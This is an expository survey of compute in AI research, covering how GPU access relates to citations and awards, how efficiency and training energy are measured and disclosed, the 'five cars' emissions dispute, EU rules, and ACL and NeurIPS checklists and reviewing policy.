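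A tenfold difference in capability goes with 19% more citations in one row of the table and 61% more in another. The 19% figure uses a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of extreme papers and so describes something close to the typical case. The 61% figure is an average, which depends heavily on a few papers with huge citation counts. Hardware therefore seems to matter little to an ordinary paper and more to the chance of a very big success. The other thresholds fit this, since ten times the capability added about 4 points to the chance of reaching the top 10% and also about 4 points to the chance of reaching the top 5%, which has half as many places.

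The main result depends on the comparison group. When Chen and colleagues ranked papers with OpenAlex, a public database that uses broader fields, the advantage fell to 1.26 points and could have been zero. The same measure gave 4.0 points for Findings papers and 2.4 for the two groups together. The most reasonable reading is a small positive link of uncertain size.

### Awards

Awards are much rarer than highly cited papers. Only 111 of the 5,357 papers in this part of the analysis, or about 2%, won one. Total capability showed no clear link with awards. When Chen and colleagues separated the number of GPUs from how new they were, newer chips made no difference, but having ten times as many GPUs was associated with 1.71 times the odds of an award, which would raise a 2.1% chance to about 3.5%.

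The range of uncertainty is wide (1.19 to 2.44 times the odds), and the calculation is based on those 111 winners. Award committees also tend to see ambitious projects, and a project with many GPUs may have had more people, time and money. But the pattern held under a method designed for rare events, so it is harder to dismiss than the result for total capability.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

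Hao and colleagues found only a modest link between the number of GPUs and citations, and a stronger one between total speed and citations. Chen and colleagues found a more consistent link for the number of GPUs than for total speed. Both studies use nearly the same measure of total speed, so something else must explain the different results.

The findings most likely differ because the studies compare different things. Hao and colleagues relate institutions' hardware to their average citations per paper, without adjusting for year or topic. Averages smooth out the luck of individual papers, so a trend among institutions can look strong even if hardware predicts little about any single paper. Institutions with high total computing speed can also afford the newest chips, and are often large, famous and good at publicity. A plain count of GPUs treats an old gaming card and an H100 alike, so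 it is a poorer guide to wealth.

Publication date also affects the comparison. In the papers that Chen and colleagues studied, the median hardware capability rose from about 91 teraflops in 2020 to 1,248, or four A100s, in 2025. Newer papers therefore tend to have more powerful hardware but have had less time to collect citations. Hao and colleagues counted citations up to March 2025, which gave some 2022 papers almost three years to collect them and some late-2024 papers about three months. Without an adjustment for age, this would hide part of any advantage from hardware. The mix of conferences could instead exaggerate the advantage, because machine-learning papers generally collect more citations than language papers.

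Hao and colleagues found no significant difference in GPUs between academic and industrial papers, but Chen and colleagues found a clear one. Their full model implies that company teams working alone report about three times the capability of comparable academic teams, and mixed teams about 1.7 times, though they warn against reading much into the separate figures for collaborations. The studies disagree partly because they classify papers differently. Hao and colleagues use the senior author's first institution, so a project led by a professor and run on a company's cluster counts as academic. Chen and colleagues treat a paper as involving industry if any author works at a company.

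Some of the disagreement is only about emphasis. Hao and colleagues found that papers on pretraining used significantly more GPUs than papers on fine-tuning or using existing models, but pretraining made up only 13% of their papers. Chen and colleagues found that papers about software agents, code and language modelling used the most hardware, and papers on older subjects such as grammar and sentiment analysis used the least. Both groups describe a field where most published work needs a few GPUs and a small part needs very many.

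### Whether the hardware is the cause

Company papers have both more hardware and more citations, but the hardware may not be the cause. *Who should I Collaborate with?* (2023) reports that language papers with company authors, alone or with academics, had more impact than purely academic ones. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) reports that joint papers averaged three times as many citations as university papers, though most papers in every group had fewer than ten. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds a similar pattern for papers funded by large technology companies. Companies also have private data and well-known names, either of which could attract citations without extra hardware.

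Chen and colleagues tried to account for some of this by controlling for the authors' earlier citations, the team's publishing experience, the visibility of its institutions and the type of collaboration. The advantage from ten times the capability fell from 3.13 points to 2.74, and to 2.65 when they also controlled for whether the team had released its code or data. So reputation, as far as these measures capture it, explains only about an eighth of the link. None of the measures would capture the talent of a particular student or the ambition of a particular project.

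Other problems, such as rough data, would make the effect look smaller than it is. If errors in the reported hardware are random, they weaken the estimated link in proportion to their share of the measured variation. If that share were 40%, for example, the 3.52 points would correspond to a true figure of about 5.9. The data must contain a good deal of error, because papers often understate their GPUs and almost never give running times.

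Adjusting for topic can also remove part of the effect of hardware. Suppose that papers on topic A need eight GPUs and average 60 citations, papers on topic B need one and average 20, and hardware makes no difference within either topic. A study that compares papers only within topics would find no benefit from GPUs, but a group that obtained eight GPUs and moved from B to A would triple its average citations. This concern is realistic, because Besiroglu and colleagues argue that academics are moving towards research that needs less compute. Without the adjustment, however, a study would mistake the popularity of a topic for an effect of hardware.

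Studying only accepted papers causes a subtler distortion. If reviewers accepted any paper with either a very good idea or very thorough experiments, the accepted papers with few GPUs would tend to have better ideas than those with many, and might therefore earn as many citations. Hardware would then look irrelevant among published papers even though it had helped many of them get published. The similar results for Findings papers are mildly reassuring, but those papers had also passed review.

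Missing GPU reports may matter less than one would fear, at least with respect to companies. Chen and colleagues checked whether industry participation, collaboration or the number of institutions predicted which papers disclosed their GPUs, and found almost no relation once they allowed for year, conference and topic. They couldn't check whether teams with little hardware were less likely to report it, because they didn't know what hardware the non-reporting papers used. Papers that only query commercial models over the internet are also a problem, because they may depend on thousands of GPUs in a company's data centre and report none. This affects recent papers most, and the citation results stop at 2023, so they cover a period when fewer researchers worked that way.

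Public computing programmes could remove these problems, which better statistics on published papers won't. The programmes turn down or cut back many requests, and applicants who narrowly received GPU time should resemble those who narrowly missed it in most other ways. Comparing the two groups' later submissions, publications and citations would come much closer to isolating the effect of hardware. If a programme had more good proposals than it could supply with GPUs and chose among them by lottery, the comparison would be better still, and it would also include projects that ended without a paper.

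## How efficiency and energy are measured and disclosed

The studies of citations and awards used the GPUs that authors named as a proxy for compute, because few papers report how long the GPUs ran. Authors who do report compute use can choose among several measures, and the choice can change whether a model looks efficient.

Schwartz and colleagues preferred to measure efficiency in floating-point operations (FLOP), which, unlike running time, energy use and carbon emissions, don't depend on the hardware. Many language-processing papers instead report the number of parameters, which indicates how much memory a model needs.

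### When the ranking flips

Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Efficiency Misnomer* that no single measure of efficiency is enough. One of their examples is the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and treats each as a token. They compared four versions that differ only in patch size.

| Patch size (pixels) | Tokens per picture | Parameters | FLOP per picture | Time per picture |
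|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 785 | 86.5 million | 78.5 billion | 7.17 ms |
| 16 × 16 | 197 | 86.6 million | 17.6 billion | 1.30 ms |
| 32 × 32 | 50 | 88.2 million | 4.4 billion | 0.39 ms |
| 64 × 64 | 17 | 95.3 million | 0.93 billion | 0.11 ms |

The version with the smallest patches has the fewest parameters, but it needs 84 times as much calculation and takes 65 times as long as the version with the largest patches, which has the most. The layer that reads in a patch needs more parameters when the patch is bigger (9.4 million for the largest, about 150,000 for the smallest). The rest of the model uses the same parameters for every token, so its calculation grows with the number of tokens, and smaller patches produce more tokens. These figures don't measure accuracy, which the extra calculation may well improve because smaller patches show the model finer detail.

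The ranking of language models by efficiency can depend on the measure used. The Universal Transformer reuses one set of parameters in every layer, so it has few parameters but does as much calculation as a model with many more. The Switch Transformer has a huge number of parameters divided among "experts" and sends each token through only a small part of them. Dehghani and colleagues found that the Universal Transformer did well for its parameter count and the Switch Transformer did badly, but the ranking reversed when they measured FLOP or speed instead.

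FLOP counts can also be misleading. The EfficientNet image models did very well on accuracy per FLOP, as expected, because their designers had searched for designs with few FLOP. On an Nvidia V100 GPU, however, the rival Swin Transformers were more accurate for the same running time.

Training time is easy to manipulate. A team can choose settings that make a model improve quickly at first but finish at a lower score. The team can then report nearly the same accuracy as a rival model in a fraction of the time, though the rival's developers may never have tried to train it quickly. Schwartz and colleagues criticized the same kind of uneven tuning in comparisons of accuracy.

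Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting every available efficiency measure and limiting claims to the set-up tested. They concede that the measures usually agree among versions of a single model family, so one may be enough there. Disagreement between measures matters most when a paper compares a new design with an old one, which is also when researchers have the most reason to pick a flattering measure.

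### FLOP against measured work

A recent replication shows that FLOP counts can predict running time only loosely. *FLOPs vs Real Work* (Barba Roque and Cruz, 2026) repeated experiments from *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations* (2021) on convolutional layers, the building blocks of many image-recognition networks. The original used a 2019 laptop GPU, and the replication used an RTX 4090, a gaming card about ten times as fast on these tests.

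In some experiments, changing a layer's shape while keeping its FLOP count constant still changed the running time. The GPU could spread the work of a larger image across its cores more easily than that of a larger filter (the small grid of numbers that the layer slides over the image).

Finer measurements also showed sudden changes in running time. In one test, running time rose with filter size and then dropped from 0.69 to 0.44 milliseconds, so that the layer ran faster than one with fewer FLOP. In another, layers whose number of output channels was a multiple of four ran 17–20% faster than layers with slightly more or fewer channels, so adding a channel could make a layer faster.

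The 2021 study had proposed a formula to correct FLOP counts for such effects. In the replication, the formula's estimates came within about 5% of the measured times in one experiment but were far too low in most of the others. This may be partly because Barba Roque and Cruz had to guess how the original team had fitted the formula, since its code hadn't been published. The replication also tested single layers on one GPU and measured time, not energy. But *The Framework Tax* (2023), a study of language models, also reports that FLOP and parameter counts often fail to predict real-world efficiency.

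Energy is harder still to predict from FLOP, because moving data to and from memory also takes power. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning*, models the energy of one training step as

$$E = \epsilon_{\text{comp}} \cdot C + \epsilon_{\text{mem}} \cdot M + E_0$$

where C is the number of FLOP, M is the number of bytes moved, the two ε are the energy cost of each, and E₀ is a fixed overhead. Using several GPUs adds a further loss, because they have to exchange results. With the values fitted in the paper, eight GPUs that share the training data run about 7.5 times as fast as one. If each draws the same power as before, the job uses about 7% more energy. The experiments cover only fine-tuning of BERT models.

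Running time can fall while energy use stays the same or rises. Zschache and Hartwig (2025) found this in *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, where language models sorted public comments about a nuclear-waste site by topic. With more GPUs, the models finished sooner but used no less energy, and sometimes more. Running time predicted energy use almost perfectly only among runs with the same number of GPUs.

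In the same test, the most accurate system was a simple linear classifier applied to the output of a small pretrained text encoder. It used far less energy than any of the large models. It had somewhat of an advantage because it had learned from 189 labelled comments, while the large models were given no examples.

### An energy estimate, step by step

Most published estimates of training energy follow a formula that Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, set out:

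$$\text{energy} = \text{hours} \times \text{chips} \times \text{average power per chip} \times \text{PUE}$$

$$\text{emissions} = \text{energy} \times \text{carbon intensity of the grid}$$

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the electricity a whole data centre uses divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and other overheads add 20% to the equipment's electricity use. Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas released per kilowatt-hour, with gases other than carbon dioxide converted to an equivalent amount of it.

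The 7-billion-parameter run priced earlier took about 58,000 H100 GPU-hours. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, measured an average of just over 600 watts per H100 during active training. The other factors below come from Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, and describe a data centre in Texas.

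| Step | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours × GPU power | 58,000 × 0.6 kW | 35 MWh |
| Rest of the servers and other computing equipment | × 1.74 | 61 MWh |
| Cooling and other overhead (PUE) | × 1.2 | 73 MWh |
| Carbon intensity of the grid | × 0.332 kg per kWh | 24 tonnes |

This estimate depends on the choice made for each factor. Meta's developers assumed that the GPUs in their Llama training runs drew full power throughout, and the same assumption here would raise the estimate by a sixth. Leaving out the servers' other components, as many accounts do, would cut it by more than 40%.

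The last factor, the carbon intensity of electricity, is the most contentious because it depends partly on how purchases of clean electricity are counted. For Google's data centre in Iowa, Patterson and colleagues give 0.478 kg of CO2e per kilowatt-hour for the local grid, and 0.080 kg after subtracting the clean electricity that Google buys on that grid in the same hour. The same 73 megawatt-hours would produce 35 tonnes by the first figure and 6 by the second.

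A real training run suggests that the estimated number of hours is also too low. The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2 7B, a model of the same size, on 4 trillion tokens, using 157 MWh for the GPUs and data-centre overhead. That is 79 MWh per 2 trillion tokens, compared with 42 MWh in the estimate above, also including overhead. The most likely reason is that the institute's GPUs sustained only about half the speed assumed here. In that case, the rental bill would also nearly double.

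Models can also rank differently on energy use than on carbon emissions. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, list 86 MWh and 47 tonnes of carbon emissions for training Google's T5, and 520 MWh and 30 tonnes for the open model BLOOM. BLOOM used about six times as much electricity but caused lower emissions, mainly because its developers trained it in France, where most electricity is nuclear.

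### The "five cars" dispute

In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) ran several language models for up to a day each, measured the power drawn, and multiplied it by the training times that the developers had published. They estimated that training one large transformer on eight GPUs produced 192 pounds of emissions, about a tenth of one passenger's emissions on a round-trip flight between New York and San Francisco.

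Strubell and colleagues also estimated the emissions from neural architecture search, in which a program trains thousands of candidate designs and keeps the best. Google researchers had used such a search to find the Evolved Transformer, and reported that it took 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues assumed that each step took as long as a step of the large transformer, which gave 274,120 hours on eight GPUs. At 1,515 watts, a PUE of 1.58 and 0.954 pounds of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour, the search would have emitted 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes. That is about as much as five average cars emit over their lifetimes, at 126,000 pounds each including fuel.

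Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, redid the calculation two years later. Some of them had run the original search and knew details that were hard to work out from the paper.

| | Strubell and colleagues | Patterson and colleagues, same type of GPU | Patterson and colleagues, Google's own equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained in the search | Full-size | Small stand-in | Small stand-in |
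| Chip-hours | 2.2 million | 117,000 | 33,000 |
| Power per chip | 189 W | 189 W | 208 W |
| PUE | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.10 |
| Grid (kg per kWh) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Emissions | 284 tonnes | 15.2 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes |

The first correction fixes an error. To save money, the Google researchers had searched with a smaller transformer, which needed 2.3 times less compute per step, and had given it an eighth as much text per step. Accounting for both reduces the estimate almost 19-fold.

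The second correction accounts for the hardware and data centre Google used. Strubell and colleagues estimated what the search would emit on ordinary GPUs in an average American data centre, while Patterson and colleagues calculated what it had emitted on Google's TPUs in Georgia. The faster chips account for most of the remaining fivefold reduction, and the more efficient building accounts for the rest. Clean power did not contribute, because the grid in Georgia was about as carbon-intensive as the American average.

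For someone without Google's equipment, 15.2 tonnes is therefore the relevant figure, and it may be too low. When Patterson and colleagues measured the same type of GPU along with its share of the server, they found an average of 271 watts rather than 189. That would raise the figure to about 22 tonnes, still less than half of a car's lifetime emissions.

Much of the 2019 paper still holds. Its estimate of the energy used in a single training run was, if anything, too low. It gave 201 kilowatt-hours for the large transformer, while Patterson and colleagues got 316.

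Strubell and colleagues based their estimate of development costs on the logs of one of their own projects, not on the architecture search. The project produced a language-analysis model whose paper had won a best-paper award. Over 172 days they had run 4,789 jobs, which took 27 years of GPU time. Training the model once would have cost $52 to $175 on rented GPUs, while the whole project would have cost $103,000 to $350,000. Patterson and colleagues agree that the final run doesn't reflect the total cost, and they support the call to publish training times and hardware.

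The figure also took on a life of its own in the press, which treated it as the cost of training any AI model. The paper's own table made this easy, because it listed the search under the heading "Training one model". Patterson and colleagues point out that a search happens once and that others can reuse the result. By their estimate, the Evolved Transformer saved 48.5 tonnes in training one later Google chatbot, 15 times what the search had emitted. (This counts as a saving only if Google would have trained the chatbot anyway.)

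Five cars is far too low an estimate for today's large models. Luccioni and colleagues, who include Strubell, cite Meta's figure of 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, which is about 200 cars. Meta's figure also counts against the forecast in the title of a follow-up by Google researchers, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022). That paper reported that better models, chips, buildings and locations had cut the emissions of one training task 65-fold, but developers have since trained much larger models.

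### Counting development as well as the final run

In 2022, a team led by Sasha Luccioni published an unusually complete account of BLOOM's carbon footprint. It covered the electricity for training, the manufacture of the hardware and the power the cluster drew while idle. Researchers at the Allen Institute then used a similar method for their OLMo models and also counted the runs before the final ones, using their logs.

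| Tonnes of CO₂ equivalent | OLMo models, 2025 account | Olmo 3, 2026 account |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 312 | 647 |
| Development runs | 159 | 2,757 |
| Generating synthetic training data | – | 675 |
| Manufacturing the hardware | 22 | 172 |
| Total | 493 | 4,251 |

The total rose more than eightfold, partly because the 2026 figures include the rest of the servers, while the 2025 figures cover only GPU power and data-centre overhead. Applying the same factor of 1.74 to the older models would bring their total to about 840 tonnes, making the increase about fivefold.

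These accounts give values for H, the factor for experiments that Schwartz and colleagues said papers leave out. Morrison and colleagues report that Olmo 3 took 8.34 million H100-hours, 5.6 times the 1.49 million used by the final runs that produced the released models. For pretraining alone the ratio was about 3.2, close to the factor of three assumed in the earlier price example. At every later stage, development took more than 91% of the compute because the final runs were short and the team tried many recipes.

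The 2026 paper says that development had previously made up about half of total compute, but in the 2025 account it used about half as much energy as final training, or a third of the combined total. The rise to 82% of GPU-hours in 2026 is therefore steeper than the newer paper suggests. Olmo 3 isn't a frontier model, but Morrison and colleagues cite an analysis of financial disclosures in which final training runs made up only 10–23% of research compute spending at three major AI companies.

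Training a model to reason adds to the energy used after pretraining. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the later training stages specific to the reasoning version took 98 MWh, 17 times as much as those for the version that answers directly. Most of this energy was used for reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote practice answers that averaged over 10,000 tokens. Writing these answers took 87% of the energy, and the GPUs that updated the model spent about three quarters of their time waiting for them. Pretraining the same model took 1,423 MWh, so it still accounted for most of the energy used in the final runs.

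Even these accounts have gaps. Nvidia doesn't publish the emissions from making its GPUs, so both papers reuse the BLOOM team's estimate of 3.7 tonnes per eight-GPU server and spread it over four years. Neither total includes the transport or disposal of hardware, or the use of the models after release. The 2026 total also uses the carbon intensity of the Texas grid for synthetic data that the team generated on a supercomputer in Tennessee.

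Morrison and colleagues had to simulate use of their models in 2025, because their institute didn't run a public service with them. They sent the same 2,400 requests to OLMo 2 7B at different rates. When the requests arrived all at once, the GPU could process many together and used about 0.0075 watt-hours each. At one request per second, it used 0.15 watt-hours each, 20 times as much. Depending on the rate, the model would have to answer between 1 billion and 21 billion requests before using it emitted as much carbon as its final training run did.

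### What companies say about use

Energy per request matters because popular models handle so many requests. Nvidia and Amazon both estimated in 2019 that inference made up at least 80% of machine-learning computing, though both sold hardware for it.

For years the widely quoted figure for the energy used by a ChatGPT request, 3 watt-hours or "ten times a Google search", was a guess. Luccioni and colleagues traced it to Alphabet's chairman, who told Reuters in 2023 that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Someone then multiplied that by 0.3 watt-hours per search, from a 2009 Google blog post. In April 2025 the researchers examined 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use, and 53 repeated the figure or the comparison.

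*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), which Google published in August, reports that the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. AI chips accounted for 0.14 of this, processors and memory for 0.06, idle machines kept ready for 0.02, and data-centre overhead for 0.02. A narrower method that others had used gives 0.10 watt-hours for the same service. The 12.3 gigawatt-hours used to develop Olmo 3 would cover about 51 billion prompts at 0.24 watt-hours each.

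The breakdown is useful, but the median describes only a typical prompt, and a small share of long reasoning tasks could use most of the energy without changing the median. The figure also covers only text prompts and excludes training. To estimate the total energy used by text prompts, an outsider would need the average per prompt and the number of prompts.

In July 2025, the French developer Mistral published a life-cycle study of its model Mistral Large 2. Mistral estimated that a 400-token answer emits 1.14 grams of CO₂ equivalent, and that the model's total emissions after 18 months of use were 20,400 tonnes. That total includes manufacturing the hardware, which Google's energy figure doesn't, but it combines training with use, so readers can't tell how much each contributed. The two companies' figures can't be used to rank their models, because they are in different units and cover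 different things.

### Who discloses, and what the law requires

Luccioni and colleagues checked 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025, using Epoch AI's hand-picked list. None of the developers stated a model's energy use or emissions before 2019. The share who did peaked at 10% in 2022 and then fell, as companies began to treat the details of their models as trade secrets. By the first quarter of 2025, most new models on the list came with too little information for outsiders even to estimate their energy use or emissions.

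OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Of the 20 models its customers used most in May 2025, only Llama 3.3 70B came with direct energy figures. Models with such figures handled 2% of the tokens. Another 14% went through models whose developers had released the parameters or training compute, which let outsiders make estimates, and the remaining 84% went through models with no such information. OpenRouter mostly serves software developers and doesn't cover ChatGPT's own app, so these shares don't describe all AI use.

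*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found little improvement. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, disclosed none of the key information on the environmental impact of building their models. Mistral was also among the ten, despite its July study, perhaps because the index examined a different model. Companies may fear that energy figures would reveal a model's size or running cost. Luccioni and colleagues reply that food companies list their ingredients and still compete.

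The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the model's energy consumption, which they may estimate from the compute used if they don't know it. The Act doesn't specify whether this covers development runs or later use. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 120 times the compute of the run priced earlier.

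These duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Providers of models already on the market by the start date have until August 2027 to comply. Providers must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request but don't have to publish it, so the rule doesn't help researchers compare models.

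Public reporting is still voluntary. The Act encourages codes of conduct on environmental sustainability, and a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2024 would have set up a voluntary reporting system. In February 2025, France and two United Nations agencies launched the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which offers guides and tools for measuring the footprint of AI systems. *How can AI accelerate the green transition?* (2026) considers highly ambitious international regulation unrealistic for now and recommends environmental labels for AI systems instead. Anyone designing such labels would have to decide what to count, since the results of Google's two methods differ by a factor of 2.4 for the same prompts.

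## Conference rules on reporting compute and on reviewing

Conferences can press researchers to report compute more directly than governments can, because they choose which papers to publish and can set conditions for submission. Since about 2020, the main conferences in language processing and machine learning have required authors to fill in a checklist about their experiments, including the hardware they used. The language-processing checklist grew out of an attempt to fix the uneven tuning that Schwartz and colleagues had criticized.

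### A score for every budget

Researchers usually try many hyperparameter settings and report the best score on a validation set (examples set aside for making such choices). That score depends partly on how many settings they had the compute to try. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Jesse Dodge, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote *Green AI*, proposed that researchers report expected validation performance. This is the expected best score after trying n randomly chosen settings, given for each n up to the number the team tried.

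Drawing this curve takes no extra experiments. Suppose a team has tried B random settings and sorted the scores from lowest to highest, $v_1$ to $v_B$. The method treats each new try as a random draw from those B scores, so the chance that all n tries land on the k-th lowest score or below is $(k/B)^n$. The expected best score is then

$$E[\text{best of } n] = \sum_{k=1}^{B} v_k\left[\left(\frac{k}{B}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{B}\right)^n\right]$$

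The bracket is the chance that $v_k$ turns out to be the best of the n tries.

In an invented example, a team tries five settings of a simple model, which score 80, 81, 82, 83 and 84%, and five settings of a complex one, which score 60, 70, 78, 84 and 90%. Two draws from five scores have 25 equally likely outcomes. For the complex model, the best score is 90 in nine of these, 84 in seven, 78 in five, 70 in three and 60 in one, so the average best score is 82.3%.

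| Tries | Simple model | Complex model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 76.4% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 82.3% |
| 3 | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| 5 | 83.6% | 87.5% |

A conventional paper would report 90% against 84% and recommend the complex model. That is good advice for a team that can make three tries, but not for a team that can make only one. Dodge and colleagues found the same pattern in a real task, sorting film reviews into five grades from very negative to very positive. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did better with up to ten tries, and a neural network did better with more.

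Tries also differ in how much compute they use. If each try takes one GPU-hour for the simple model and ten for the complex one, a team with 20 GPU-hours can expect about 84.0% from 20 tries of the simple model or 82.3% from two tries of the complex one. The complex model does better only once the team has 30 GPU-hours.

One weakness of the curve is that its formula lets the same setting come up more than once, which is why five tries of the complex model give 87.5% and not 90%. Without repeats, the complex model is already ahead at two tries, with an expected best of 83.8% against 83.0% for the simple one. Raphael Tang and colleagues showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) that the original formula's estimates are too low on average, and proposed an alternative that corrects this. The method also assumes that settings are chosen at random, but many people tune by hand and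 learn from each attempt. It is of little use to a developer that trains its largest model only once.

### From proposal to checklist

Dodge and colleagues also looked at 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018 and found that 74% gave some information about the best hyperparameters, but at most 10% gave details of the search that found them. So they drew up a list of things to report, including the hardware, the average running time, and the number of search trials. In 2020 the ACL conferences turned this list into the NLP Reproducibility Checklist, which authors had to complete when submitting a paper.

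NeurIPS developed its own checklist over the same period. Under the current version, authors should report the type of hardware, the memory and the running time of each experiment, and disclose whether the whole project took more compute than the paper reports.

ACL Rolling Review combined these lists with one on the responsible use of data. The chairs of the 2022 NAACL conference wrote the combined list with Dodge. Item C1 covers the number of parameters in the models used, the total computational budget (GPU-hours, for example) and the computing infrastructure. Authors should count every experiment, including unsuccessful ones, and may estimate if they have no exact figures. A team that trained the 7-billion-parameter model priced earlier, and ran 100 trials each using 2% of its compute, would therefore report about 174,000 GPU-hours rather than 58,000. The larger figure includes H, the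 compute used by the experiments behind the final run.

The item fits some papers badly. A team that only sends questions to a commercial model usually can't know how many parameters the model has or how many GPUs ran it, so its honest answer is "No" with an explanation.

Other items cover the hyperparameter search, including runs that the team stopped early, and the spread of results over repeated runs. Dodge's curve appears there as one of several tools authors might use. This is much weaker than the original proposal, which would have made the curve a standard way to present results.

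Authors lose little by answering "No" on the form. ACL Rolling Review accepts a justified "No" and says it isn't grounds for rejection, so a paper can leave out its GPU-hours as long as the authors explain why. Editors do reject papers without review if the authors systematically fail to point to the relevant section or give a reason. Since December 2024, ACL Rolling Review has also told reviewers to flag egregious cases, such as authors who answer "yes" to everything, including questions that don't apply to their work.

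Conference checklists still cover compute better than most aspects of a fair experiment. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) compares the ACL and NeurIPS checklists with 22 known concerns about how researchers evaluate language models. The ACL checklist covers eight of them and the NeurIPS checklist six, and 14 have no specific item in either. Both checklists cover computing resources.

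### What reviewers may ask for

Checklists cover what authors disclose, but reviewers can also make a paper more expensive by demanding another experiment. The ACL's Executive Committee appointed a working group on this and related problems. The group's *Efficient NLP policy document* (Arase, Blunsom and colleagues, 2021) asked members to comment on its draft recommendations by 19 November 2021. The group wanted to act because the growth in compute was excluding much of the community from work on the best models and using more and more energy. It based its recommendations partly on the 2021 ACL survey, in which many respondents complained that reviewers had asked them for experiments they couldn't afford.

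The ACL's current rules are similar. Item C1 makes reporting compute part of the submission, reviewers must justify requests for extra experiments, and EMNLP has a track for efficient methods. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the working group, because the same few people were pushing for changes in several places at once. Dodge, for example, sat on the working group and helped write the 2022 checklist. The checklist's budget item also has precedents in the 2020 list and at NeurIPS.

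ACL Rolling Review's reviewer instructions list common but bad reasons for rejecting a paper. Three of them relate directly to the complaint that the field rewards whoever can pay for enough compute to get the highest score.

One objection is that the results don't beat the state of the art (SOTA). The editors answer that "SOTA results are neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution", and list efficiency among the other things an engineering paper might improve. Lacking a top score isn't a fault if the authors don't claim one.

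Another is that the paper could have included an extra experiment. Reviewers can always think of one, but a paper "only needs to present sufficient evidence for the claim". Further experiments belong among the reviewer's suggestions. A reviewer who thinks a comparison is essential has to explain why.

The third is that the authors should have compared their method with a closed commercial model. The editors consider this "only reasonable if it directly bears on the claim", since outsiders know little about such models and can't rule out that the models were trained on the test questions.

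The instructions on scoring also mention efficiency. Reviewers score soundness, excitement and the paper overall separately, and the editors cite an improvement in an algorithm's efficiency as an example of work that may not seem exciting but can still be a significant contribution.

The editors say they collected these heuristics from past conferences, so reviewers evidently did reject papers for lacking a top score. This is better evidence of reviewers' behaviour than a count of published papers, but it doesn't show how often such rejections happened.

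Authors have been able to report such reviews since October 2024. An area chair, who oversees several reviewers, judges the complaint and takes it into account when summarising the reviews. Since May 2025 the organisers can also bar "highly irresponsible" reviewers from submitting to the next cycle. Their examples are reviews that are extremely terse, unprofessional or machine-written, which don't cover a polite demand for $50,000 worth of experiments.

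Other parts of the same instructions increase the compute that papers require. Reviewers should object if authors tuned a competing method badly or left out tests of statistical significance. Both objections protect the scientific clarity that Dodge and colleagues wanted, but authors can often satisfy them only by running more experiments. Repeating each experiment with five random starting points, a usual way to get error bars, multiplies its compute by five. The number of necessary experiments can therefore keep rising despite a rule against needless ones.

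Nobody seems to have measured whether reviewers changed their behaviour. The data to test this may exist, because ACL Rolling Review collects anonymised reviews from authors and reviewers who agree to share them. A researcher could count requests for extra experiments before and after the rules changed, and see how often area chairs overruled those requests.

### Whether authors comply

*Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), which Dodge co-wrote, analysed 10,405 sets of answers to the 2020 checklist. It found signs that authors reported more about efficiency, validation scores and hyperparameters after the checklist was introduced.

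It also found that submissions with more "Yes" answers had a higher acceptance rate. A "Yes" was associated with more acceptances for all but three items on the list, and with a higher reproducibility score from the reviewers for all but one.

Reporting doesn't necessarily improve a paper's chances of acceptance. Authors who gave the same answer to every question had a lower acceptance rate, and the researchers suspected that many of these forms didn't describe the paper accurately. If ticking boxes alone had helped, ticking all of them would have been the best strategy. The researchers took the lower rate as a sign that reviewers judged the papers themselves, as the conferences had intended.

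That leaves two explanations. Reviewers may have trusted papers more when they could see how the authors had run the experiments, in which case better reporting caused some acceptances. Or the groups that reported more may also have written better papers. A well-organised lab with plenty of GPUs and a full-time engineer keeps logs, runs thorough experiments and writes clear papers, so it would tick more boxes and have more papers accepted even if no reviewer cared about GPU-hours. The checklist answers can't show which explanation is right, because every author had to fill in the form and there was no comparable group without it. A conference could have tested this by giving the checklist to a random half of its authors.

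However, authors said they would release their code in only 46% of submissions. "No" can hardly have seemed an attractive answer, so they weren't simply ticking whatever looked good.

A later audit, *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026), examines the answers at EMNLP 2025 and defines compliance as how often authors answered "Yes". This usefully shows what authors are willing to state about their papers, but a "Yes" to C1 could mean that a paper gives a full account of GPU-hours or only names a graphics card in one sentence.

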